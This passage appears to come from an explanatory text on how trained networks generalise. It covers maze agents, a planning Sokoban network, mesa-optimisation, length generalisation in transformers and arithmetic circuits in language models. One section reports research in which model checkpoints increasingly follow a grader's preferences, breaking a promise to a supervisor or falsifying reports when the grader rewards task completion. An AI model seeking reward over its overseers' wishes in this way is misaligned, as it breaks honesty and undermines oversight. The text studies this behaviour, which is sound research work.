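### Forecasting what an agent will pursue

Researchers can sometimes forecast an agent's aim from its training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports that shape tended to matter more than colour in a different set of mazes, so neither result can be generalised to all agents.

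Brown and Young trained some agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, and others to reach two different objects in successive stages of training. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects and counted how often it reached each object first. The choices were fairly consistent. The researchers used some of an agent's choices to give every object a score, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs.

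To predict these choices from the training alone, they modelled an object's value as the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on a goal raises its value to a fixed level, with the increase split between its colour and shape according to how readily the network learns each one. If two objects have values *v*₁ and *v*₂, the odds of reaching the first rather than the second are e^(*v*₁ − *v*₂) to 1.

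Suppose, with invented numbers, that all values start at 0, training raises a goal to 3, and the network learns shape twice as readily as colour:

| Training | Cross | Ring | Red | Value of red cross | Value of red ring | Value of blue cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 3.67 | 3 | 2 |

After the first stage, the agent should choose a blue cross over a red ring 73% of the time. After the second, it should still choose the red cross over the ring it has just trained on 66% of the time. The value of "ring" is also lower than the 2 it would have reached without the first stage, because "red" already provided part of the goal's value. Brown and Young observed both effects in real agents, where old values persisted and limited how much new ones grew.

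The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. Each agent's network has 4.8 million weights, but the model describes each agent with ten numbers, plus 57 settings shared by all 298 agents. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the model may not yet fully capture the effects of order.

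This is good evidence that an agent's aims can depend on its training in a regular way. But Brown and Young designed their world so that every goal is a combination of a few colours and shapes. A list of such combinations would not have included "go right", which is what the agent learned to do in CoinRun.

### A network that plans its moves

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull, so a single wrong push, such as one into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network with 1.29 million weights on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid. They rewarded it for placing boxes and finishing levels, with a small penalty for every step. They did not build in a planning procedure or the rules for how boxes move.

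The network's hidden state holds a set of numbers for each square, which the network updates several times before each move. The researchers trained probes to read the agent's future moves from this state. For each square, the most useful probe estimated which way the agent would next push a box from there. It predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance.

To test whether the network used this information, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the hidden state so that the probe gave a different direction. The box then moved in the new direction in 49% of cases. Many failures involved directions that would have trapped the box. The figure rose to 82% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box.

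A probe for the agent's own future movements was also fairly accurate, but using it to edit the hidden state changed the agent's move as intended only 7% of the time. The box directions are therefore a much better candidate for the plan that guides the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) also found plans in a Sokoban network and showed through interventions that these plans affected its behaviour.

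*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how such a network builds its plan. The hidden state contains several grids of numbers, called channels. In some of them, a high number on a square means a box there will move in a particular direction. Small sets of weights, called kernels, link neighbouring squares and extend the plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Negative numbers mark obstacles.

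Here is an idealised example, in which a box on square 1 has to reach a target on square 6. Each arrow means "push a box on this square to the right":

```
Square           1     2     3     4     5     6
Level           box                          target
First update     >                       >
Second update    >     >           >     >
Third update     >     >     >     >     >
```

The two ends of the plan meet on square 3. The kernels encode how each push changes a box's position, so the network has learned part of the game's rules as well as which moves tend to work.

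### Extra time and larger levels

If the network improves its plan with each update, more updates should help. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by adding "thinking steps", in which the network receives the same screen again and its chosen move has no effect. Six of these steps at the start of a level increased the success rate by 4.7%, and the plans that the probe extracted became longer and more accurate. In levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it put the first box on a target about four moves too early when it played without them.

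The network also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, and there is strong evidence that most of this circling gave it extra time to plan. The circles usually came within the first five moves of a level, even though every step reduced the network's score. Its plans improved faster during these circles than at comparable times in other levels. Giving it six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it replaced many of its circling moves with standing still.

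The original network can't receive a larger level, because its final layers accept only a 10 by 10 grid. The researchers replaced those layers with probes that read the next move from each square and combined the readings. They left the recurrent part unchanged and tested it on a collection of other people's puzzles:

| Size of level | Solved |
|---|---|
| Within the original size | 221 of 486 (45%) |
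| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 (13%) |

The network's planning method therefore works on some levels very different from those it trained on, including some with three to four times the area and number of boxes, but it fails on most such levels. The table doesn't show how much of the decline comes from size, because the larger puzzles may also be harder and the replacement layers are imperfect. Long zigzag corridors are a cleaner test, because they need a long plan but little ingenuity. The network solved them on grids of up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. Someone who knew only that the algorithm extends the plan from both ends until they meet would not have predicted that limit.

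### Is the planner a learned optimiser?

An optimiser searches through possibilities for one that scores well by some objective. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for weights with a low loss. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) considers whether the network it trains could also be an optimiser. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser and the training method the base optimiser. A mesa-optimiser's objective could differ from the one used in training.

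Something can serve a purpose without being an optimiser. In the paper's example, people have optimised bottle caps to keep water in, but a bottle cap doesn't search for ways to do so. Likewise, a CoinRun agent that always runs right may be responding in a fixed way to what is on the screen. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

The Sokoban network comes closer, because it represents future moves and improves them before acting. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and picking the best. They found that the network revises its plan, but saw no sign that it holds competing plans at the same time or gives each a value. The benefit of thinking time also did not match how much work a standard search program needed on the same levels. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does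 not search in this sense. Bush and colleagues, however, thought its planning strongly resembled a search that runs from both ends in parallel.

This disagreement is partly about the word "search", which can cover extending a path from both ends even if the network never compares finished plans. It is still unclear whether the network contains an objective by which it scores plans. Failure to find one with a probe is only weak evidence that there is none.

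The Sokoban tests also give little evidence about whether the network has learned the intended aim. They measured how far its skill extends. Putting all the boxes on targets was the way to win in the larger levels, as in training, so the tests had no equivalent of moving the coin.

### What the grader rewards and what people want

Language models also act as agents, for instance by writing and running code. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores their attempts. A model could learn to do what users or developers want, or it could learn reward-seeking, which means doing whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two policies produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what people want.

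Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model had learned about the grader:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a fictional world in which the grader prefers one style of code and another party prefers the opposite style.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
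3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far the style of their code followed the grader's preference.

The researchers didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model may recognise such a statement as a test. They included a second party because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too, and might then follow the grader's preference to please users.

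The method was applied to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader's preferences were set against those of users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European Union law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew during training. Their choices between two parties other than the grader changed little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to any preference in the documents.

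The researchers then used documents about honesty. In the test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the models broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | Difference |
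|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two columns together show that the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. From the column in which the grader rewards honesty alone, it would look as if training had made the model more honest. A second test, in which a model had to decide whether to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

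Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models that they had trained to please a particular party, so they knew each model's aim. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it did so for the models trained to please the grader or the leadership, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible, but the check was not a complete success.

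Reward-seeking also grew unevenly, with a clear increase on the short programming tasks and the promise task but mixed results on two other sets. An alternative explanation is that later checkpoints might be better at absorbing or recalling the documents. The researchers examined this and other explanations and found none that adequately accounted for the results. The evidence that this run increased reward-seeking is therefore fairly strong, at least for the kinds of task they tested.

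The effect may not appear in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The difference could come from the models, their training or the details of the replication.

### Which strategies spread

A theory of training might predict when reward-seeking will appear. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. A separate essay, *Physics of RL*, uses a simplified mathematical model to examine when training should favour reward-seeking, and presents the hypothesis that more diverse training makes it more likely.

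An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose a model starts out 100 times as likely to use a trick that works in only one environment as to work out what the grader rewards. Each training step in an environment makes every strategy that succeeds there 1.1 times as common relative to the rest. After 100 steps in only the environment where the trick works, both strategies have grown equally, so the trick is still 100 times as common as the other strategy.

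If the 100 steps are now divided among ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick gets only ten steps of growth, while reward-seeking gets all 100. The extra 90 steps make reward-seeking about 5,300 times as common relative to each trick, which turns odds of 100 to 1 against it into 53 to 1 in its favour. Real strategies would not grow at such equal and constant rates. In the *Physics of RL* model, too, reward-seeking can dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided training is diverse enough.

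In CoinRun, varying the coin's position helped agents learn the intended aim, because running right no longer always led to the coin. But an agent that seeks whatever earns the reward will go for the coin wherever the programmers put it, as long as the coin earns the reward. Højmark and colleagues warn that adding more kinds of training tasks may therefore fail to remove reward-seeking. If the grader always rewards the intended behaviour, a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as high as one that does what its developers want.

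## Inputs longer than any seen in training

Theory predicts a trained network's behaviour better for longer inputs than for any other kind of new setting. If a transformer trained on sequences of up to 50 symbols also behaves correctly on sequences of 150, researchers call this length generalisation. The recurrent network that learned streaming parity generalised to longer inputs by feeding each state back into the same calculation. Transformers have no such loop, yet they generalise to longer inputs on some tasks and fail on others that look just as easy.

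### Programs suited to a transformer

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a rule for predicting which tasks will extend. One of their tasks is counting. Given 2 and 5, the network must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and then stop. A transformer that trained on counts of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect on counts of 100. This procedure would explain its success:

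1. If there is no output yet, write the first number in the prompt.
2. If the last number written equals the second number in the prompt, stop.
3. Otherwise, write the last number plus one.

The procedure never uses the length of the count. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so weights that carry it out for short counts can also do so for long ones. The training examples used numbers from 0 to 155, so the longer counts were new only in length.

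Zhou and colleagues defined a programming language, RASP-L, to describe which procedures suit a transformer. Each line of a RASP-L program corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A line can apply an operation at every position, or let each position select earlier positions and combine what they contain, as attention does. Programs cannot use loops. They can compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but they cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input. Position vectors that support such arithmetic on inputs of 20 symbols may not support it on inputs of 50.

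One conjecture is that a transformer will probably extend to longer inputs if a short program in RASP-L, a language made for transformers, solves the task at every length and no shorter program fits the training data but fails on other inputs. The second condition requires varied data. A network trained to count did not extend to longer counts at all when every count in training had the same length. Like theories based on description length, the conjecture treats shorter programs as simpler. Because it measures length in a language made for transformers, it partly answers the objection that what counts as "simple" depends on the network.

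| Task | Short program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Nearly perfect at 150 after training on 60 or more |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Median of 50% at 60 after training on only 10 |
| Copy a string without repeats | Yes | Perfect at 50 after training on 40 |
| Sort numbers | Yes | Strong at 50 after training on 35 or more |
| Copy a string of two repeating symbols | None found | Fails |
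| Add decimal numbers | None found | No better than chance at five extra symbols |
| Parity | None found | No better than chance at five extra symbols |

An induction head is enough to copy a string with no repeated symbols, because each symbol has only one earlier occurrence. If symbols repeat, the head finds several matches followed by different symbols.

A table like this could reflect a rule fitted to known results, so Zhou and colleagues changed a failing task so that a short program could solve it. In ordinary addition, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the last column, as in 381 + 619. Writing the answer backwards lets the network handle one carry at a time, and giving digits in the same column matching labels lets it pair them without arithmetic on positions. With both changes, most networks whose training included numbers of more than 40 digits added 50-digit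 numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible carries. With the labels but the usual digit order, networks failed on long carries until the researchers included more of them in training. These results are better evidence for the conjecture than the table.

### Counting and comparing

A weakness of the conjecture is that failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists, and RASP-L has no complete formal definition from which to prove it. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces RASP-L with an extended version of C-RASP, a precisely defined language of counting and comparison. Each line of a program gives a count or a yes-or-no answer at every position. A line can check which symbol is at that position, count the earlier positions where another line's answer is yes, add or subtract counts, compare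 them, or combine answers with "and" and "not".

The majority task asks whether a string has more *a*'s than *b*'s. Three lines solve it:

```
A(i) = number of a's up to position i
B(i) = number of b's up to position i
M(i) = yes if A(i) > B(i), otherwise no
```

The answer is the value of M at the last position. For the string *abbaa*, the program works like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
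|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | b | a | a |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| M | yes | no | no | no | yes |

A transformer can use an attention head that attends equally to all positions to tell whether an input has more *a*'s or more *b*'s. The head's average gives the share of each letter, and the letter with the larger share has the larger count. The weights don't need to change with the input's length.

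A program for parity would also start by counting the 1s, but it would then have to tell odd counts from even ones. It can't compare the count with every odd number, because each needs its own comparison and a program has a fixed number of lines. Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program solves parity. A program can check whether a string's length is even, because their version of the language allows labels that repeat with position, such as odd, even, odd, even. These labels don't help with parity, because the number of 1s so far does not follow a pattern set by position.

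### A guarantee and its test

Huang and colleagues also prove that an idealised learner will generalise to longer inputs on every task that has a C-RASP program. For each length *n*, this learner is given the right answers for all inputs of up to *n*/2 symbols. Among the transformers that reproduce these answers and can take inputs of up to *n* symbols, it picks one with nearly the lowest complexity. The complexity score includes the number of layers and heads, the size and precision of the weights, and how strongly attention depends on position alone. Once *n* is large enough, every transformer the learner picks is right on all inputs of up to *n* symbols, twice the length of the longest inputs the learner was given.

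The proof works by elimination. The correct algorithm has a fixed complexity, so the learner never has to pick one that is much more complex, which leaves finitely many candidates. Each incorrect candidate fails on some input of some length. Once the training data include such an input for every incorrect candidate, only correct ones remain.

Real training falls far short of the theorem's conditions. There are more than 10¹⁵ strings of 50 *a*'s and *b*'s, too many to train on them all, and gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the least complex solution. The theorem also doesn't specify the length at which its guarantee begins.

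Huang and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on ordinary transformers trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols. They used eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised to lengths of 101 to 150 on the 13 languages but not on the other four. One of those four, the set of strings whose last symbol other than *e* is a *b*, seems trivial to recognise. Among the algorithmic tasks, the transformers generalised on copying without repeats, but not on addition, parity or copying with repeats.

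This agreement is impressive, and standard measures of a language's complexity predicted the results much less accurately. But the researchers chose training settings partly by accuracy on inputs of length up to 100, so only the tests on the longest inputs are independent of that choice. Those inputs were at most three times as long as the training inputs.

Large-scale pretraining doesn't remove these limits entirely. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) found that pretrained language models could copy strings of up to 50 symbols almost perfectly, even when symbols repeated. But when the models copied meaningless Latin-like paragraphs of about 500 tokens, their mistakes mostly began at tokens that had several continuations in the text, where an induction head alone can't determine the next token.

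### Shortcuts that break

A transformer can do well on parity at the input lengths it was trained on, even though no C-RASP program solves parity. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) explains this success by shortcuts. An automaton needs 100 steps to process 100 symbols, but a transformer can reach the same answer with a few layers.

One shortcut, combining instructions in pairs, works for every finite automaton. In parity, for example, each digit is an instruction to keep the current state or flip it, and two neighbouring instructions can be combined into one (two flips make a keep). Repeating this reduces eight instructions to four, then two, then one. A string of 100 digits takes seven rounds, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the length.

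Parity has an even shorter shortcut. One attention layer counts the 1s, and a multilayer perceptron converts the count to odd or even. The perceptron has no general way to do this, so it has to memorise the answer for each count, as in a lookup table. The shortcut fails when the count isn't in the table.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences for every automaton. Memorising whole sequences can't explain this, because training included at most a million sequences.

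On parity, the same networks became less accurate when the share of 1s moved away from the 50% used in training, even on sequences no longer than those in training. In 100 random digits, the number of 1s lies between 35 and 65 about 99.8% of the time, so a count of 80 hardly ever occurs in training. Accuracy also depended on the count, as the shortcut implies. This supports the shortcut explanation, although Liu and colleagues did not reverse engineer the whole network.

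Accuracy dropped sharply on longer sequences, while recurrent networks stayed at 100%. Shifting the training examples to cover all the test positions helped but didn't solve the problem, so unfamiliar positions were only part of the reason for the drop.

### Writing out the steps

A transformer can imitate a recurrent network by writing down its state after each step and reading it back. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers to do this on parity, with attention that favoured recent positions, accuracy stayed perfect on inputs longer than those seen in training. Zhou and colleagues also got transformers to handle longer parity inputs by using written steps and labels on the digits. But in one format, writing intermediate steps made networks worse at finding the most frequent symbol, because the steps themselves had no short RASP-L program.

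Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, found a format for parity in which every step needs only counting, comparison and a look at the symbols just before it. For the input 1101, the network writes:

```
E O E O
```

The program first writes E for even, because it has counted no 1s yet, then alternates between O for odd and E. It stops when there is one more letter than there are 1s. The last letter gives the answer, which is odd in this example. A C-RASP program can't compute parity in one pass, but it can determine which letter to write next.

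In principle, a transformer that writes out its steps can carry out any computation. Kraus and colleagues prove that writing out steps helps less when inputs are longer than those seen in training. If the network uses a fixed set of symbols and C-RASP can produce every step, the whole task belongs to TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Most experts believe that some simple tasks lie outside this class, including tracking five items through a series of rearrangements. For such tasks, the theory predicts that the network will fail at some length beyond those seen in training, but not at which length.

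Long calculations present two obstacles: the network must copy strings with repeats, and it must find the latest value of something that has changed several times. To help with copying, Kraus and colleagues give every position its own label, so the set of symbols grows with the problem. To avoid the search for the latest value, they have the network record each change instead of each value. If a memory cell starts at 0 and the record contains three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, the cell must now contain 1. The network can work this out by comparing the two counts, without finding the latest entry. With both methods, the idealised learner can extend any computation to longer inputs.

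Researchers trained transformers on problems of up to length 30 and tested them on problems of up to length 60. On parity, the format above worked at double the training length, while a standard written solution failed. On the five-item task, answers stayed accurate up to 1.7 times the training length with labels alone, and also recording the changes improved the results further. These figures come from the three best runs for each format, which the researchers chose partly by accuracy on longer inputs, so a typical run would probably do worse.

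### How long the training inputs must be

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, asked how long training inputs must be for an ideal learner to identify the right program. The learner knows a limit on the program's size and sees the answers for all inputs up to some length. For automata with up to *n* states, a length of 2*n* − 2 is enough. Parity needs two states, so a learner that considers only two-state automata can identify it from strings of up to two digits. The task alone therefore doesn't explain why transformers have difficulty with parity.

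For one-layer C-RASP programs, the necessary training length grows at most with the square of the largest constant in the program. Chen and colleagues also found a limit for some two-layer programs. In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) derived limits for certain one- and two-layer transformers by showing that a short input can stand in for a long one. In the majority task, for example, a string of three *a*'s and two *b*'s has the same proportions as one of 600 *a*'s and 400 *b*'s, so a network that relies on proportions treats them alike.

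*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can take a program size and return a training length that is long enough for every two-layer C-RASP program of that size. The necessary length grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method of deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have proved that no such method exists. Yang and colleagues turn each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the string spells out a solution:

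1. They split the equation into small ones of the forms *x* = *c*, *x* + *y* = *z* and *x* × *y* = *z*.
2. They represent each variable's value by the number of times its letter occurs. For *x* + *y* = *z*, the program checks that the *x*'s and *y*'s together are as numerous as the *z*'s.
3. They join the strings for all the small equations and check that each variable has the same value wherever it occurs.

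Multiplication is the hard part. This string represents 2 × 3 = 6, with two *x*'s, three *y*'s and six *z*'s:

```
xx  zzyZZY  zzyZZY  zzyZZY
```

Each block must contain as many *z*'s as there are *x*'s at the start. C-RASP counts from the beginning of the string, so it can't measure a later block directly. The capital letters let the program do this indirectly. At every *y*, the program checks that the *z*'s so far exceed the *Z*'s by the number of *x*'s. At every *Y*, it checks that the *z*'s and *Z*'s are equal, so each block starts from a difference of zero.

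If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string. If someone could calculate a sufficient training length, checking all strings up to that length would show whether the program ever accepts one, and so whether the equation has a solution. Deciding that is impossible in general, so calculating the length is too. A learner that has seen only rejected strings can't tell whether the program rejects every string or accepts an enormously long one.

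The result also applies to two-layer transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention. If they round inside attention too, a limit does exist, but it grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. For example, a short program can express the rule "at least 2²⁰ *a*'s", but the shortest string it accepts has more than a million symbols. These fixed-precision transformers are also less capable, and can't compute majority at every length.

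Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers may eventually fail at great lengths in practice partly because they need very long training inputs. That is possible, but the theorem gives little reason to expect it on ordinary tasks. A sufficient training length has to work for every program of a given size, including programs that encode equations whose smallest solutions are enormous. The program for majority has three lines and encodes no such equation. The theorem also requires the learner to get every string right, whereas an engineer may accept rare mistakes. The experiments on the 13 languages show that training on 50 symbols can be enough for good results at 150.

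### A few long examples or many short ones

An engineer with limited computing power has to choose between training on more examples and training on longer ones. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, show that longer examples can be a far better use of that power. One of their tasks is to detect whether all 15 symbols of an alphabet have appeared in a string. A random string of 15 symbols contains them all about three times in a million, so nearly every training answer at that length is "no". About 60% of random 50-symbol strings contain them all.

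The theory covers fixed-precision transformers. On any task, such a network passes through a limited chain of states and never returns to an earlier one, just as a symbol that has appeared can't become unseen. Let *C* be an upper limit on the number of steps in the chain and *s* the number of different symbols. On random strings, each new symbol has at least a 1/*s* chance of causing the next step. With *N* examples of up to *K* symbols, the error on longer strings is at most

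constant / (*N* × *a*(*K*))

where *a*(*K*) is the probability of at least *C* successes in *K* tries, each with a 1/*s* chance. The constant depends on the sizes of the networks and the required confidence. For *s* = 2 and *C* = 10, these are the relative numbers of examples and symbols that give the same guarantee:

| Length *K* | *a*(*K*) | Examples needed | Symbols needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
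| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 6.6 | 99 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 28 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 40 |

There is no guarantee below 10 symbols. Just above that length, a small increase greatly reduces the number of examples needed, but the benefit soon levels off.

Henry and colleagues trained transformers in the ordinary way and saw the same pattern on three families of tasks when they tested at five times the training length. The theory's numbers are much too pessimistic for planning, because *C* becomes enormous at normal numerical precision. Engineers can still follow the general advice and make training examples long enough to contain the events that decide the answer.

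### Networks built around an algorithm

For one task, researchers can guarantee good answers on inputs of any size from a calculation on a few small examples. The task is to find shortest paths in a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by edges of given lengths. The Bellman–Ford algorithm solves it by repeatedly updating each node's distance from the start. If a node's two neighbours are currently 3 and 5 from the start, and their edges to the node have lengths 4 and 1, the routes through them have lengths 7 and 6. The node's distance becomes 6 unless it already has a shorter route. After *K* rounds of updates, each node's distance is the length of its shortest path from the start with at most *K* edges.

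A graph neural network works in a similar way, since each layer updates every node from its neighbours. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, studied a network that takes the minimum over neighbours, as Bellman–Ford does. Its loss combines the average error with a penalty for every weight that isn't zero. They prove that if the penalty is suitably small and the loss on a certain set of small graphs is within ε of its lowest possible value, then on any graph

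(1 − *M*ε) × *d* ≤ network's answer ≤ (1 + *M*ε) × *d*

where *d* is the true *K*-step distance and *M* is the number of reachable nodes in the training graphs.

The proof works by counting nonzero weights. The researchers chose training graphs that a network can fit only with a certain minimum number of nonzero weights, which is exactly the number needed to implement Bellman–Ford. A network with nearly the lowest loss has no extra nonzero weights, so it must have the same structure as Bellman–Ford. Fitting paths with different edge lengths then requires those weights to be close to the correct values.

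Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of nonzero weights, so Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of the weights' sizes instead. They trained networks to carry out two rounds on small graphs, then tested them on graphs of 1,000 nodes:

| Rounds | Average error without penalty | Average error with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.8% | 0.35% |
| Six, by applying the network three times | 9.5% | 0.41% |

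The network without the penalty also did fairly well on two rounds, probably because its design already suits the task. Its errors grew when the researchers applied it repeatedly, while the penalised network's errors hardly changed.

An engineer can use the loss on the small graphs to calculate how large the error could be on a graph of any size. Nobody can yet do this for a transformer trained on majority. But the calculation is possible only because the researchers already knew the right algorithm. They built its minimum operation into the network, chose training graphs that rule out other solutions, and used the algorithm to work out the lowest possible loss.

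## Algorithms found in language models

Nanda and colleagues' small transformer learned only modular addition, whereas a language model learns to predict the next token of general text, of which sums are a tiny part. Several groups have used ablation, probes and activation patching to test whether a language model also adds by a tidy algorithm. They studied models released between 2021 and 2024, so the error rates below are weak evidence of what current models can do.

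### Rules that vote

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two of Meta's Llama 3 models on problems such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 reads every whole number below 1,000 as a single token rather than as separate digits. In the eight-billion-weight version, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the multilayer perceptrons of the later layers compute the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough for most of the model's performance.

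Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. Two of the patterns apply to 226 − 68 = 158:

- **The result lies between 150 and 180.** A neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with such results, and its output weights raise the logits of the numbers in that range.
- **The first number is even.** Neurons with this rule are active for 226 whatever the second number is. That alone doesn't favour any answer, but later layers can combine it with the fact that 68 is even, which makes the result even.

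The range contains 31 whole numbers, 16 of them even. A further rule for results ending in 8 would leave only 158, 168 and 178. In the real model, the rules add a little to the candidates' logits rather than eliminating candidates, and the candidate with the highest total becomes the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule. The test was fairly generous, since it required only about 60% overlap between the prompts that activated a neuron most and those the rule covers. They had also written the rules themselves, after looking at the neurons.

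The ablations are better evidence. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. Removing neurons belonging to several rules that apply to the same problem lowered accuracy much further. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This is what one would expect if each answer depends on many small contributions.

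Problems that Llama-3-8B got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than those it got right, so the errors did not come from a shortage of rules. On the problems it got wrong, however, the matching neurons added slightly less to the right answer's logit.

In Pythia, the rules developed gradually, with no sign of the abrupt change seen in grokking. However, the earliest checkpoint examined was already good at arithmetic, so an abrupt change could have happened before it.

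Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama 3 models with one to eight billion weights use a common core of arithmetic heuristic neurons for plain sums, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the core neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed run corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. But the copied activity may carry the finished answer, so the repair doesn't explain why the model failed.

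### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, first examined how three language models represent numbers. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. They found that a number's vector is roughly a point on a line plus a point on each of four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. These periods suit decimal numbers, whereas the small modular adder's frequencies varied from run to run.

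The circles represent 36 + 59 as follows:

| Period of circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

Of the possible sums, only 95 and 195 fit all four positions, and the line can separate them. Several circles separate the candidates more clearly than one would, as several frequencies do in the small adder.

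Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by replacing one number's vector with an idealised helix for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the answer for the new number by 7.21. Inserting the new number's real vector raised it by 8.34, and inserting a standard compression of that vector to the same number of dimensions as the helix raised it by 6.13. The helix therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses about a number when it adds.

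In their account, attention heads copy the two helices to the last position, perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers convert it into logits. They call this the clock algorithm, after the Fourier method in small networks. The evidence for the clock is considerably weaker than the evidence for the helix, because they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, and the "pizza" networks show that circles can also support other methods. The sum's helix also mattered less in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

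### Rough size and last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the same sum, 36 + 59, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement model that imitates the original's perceptrons using 30 million "features", units that are rarely active and often respond to one recognisable thing. They then graphed how the active features influence one another and the answer on a single prompt.

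The graph for 36 + 59 contains two parallel paths:

```
about 36 + about 60      -->  sum is near 92  --+

+-->  95
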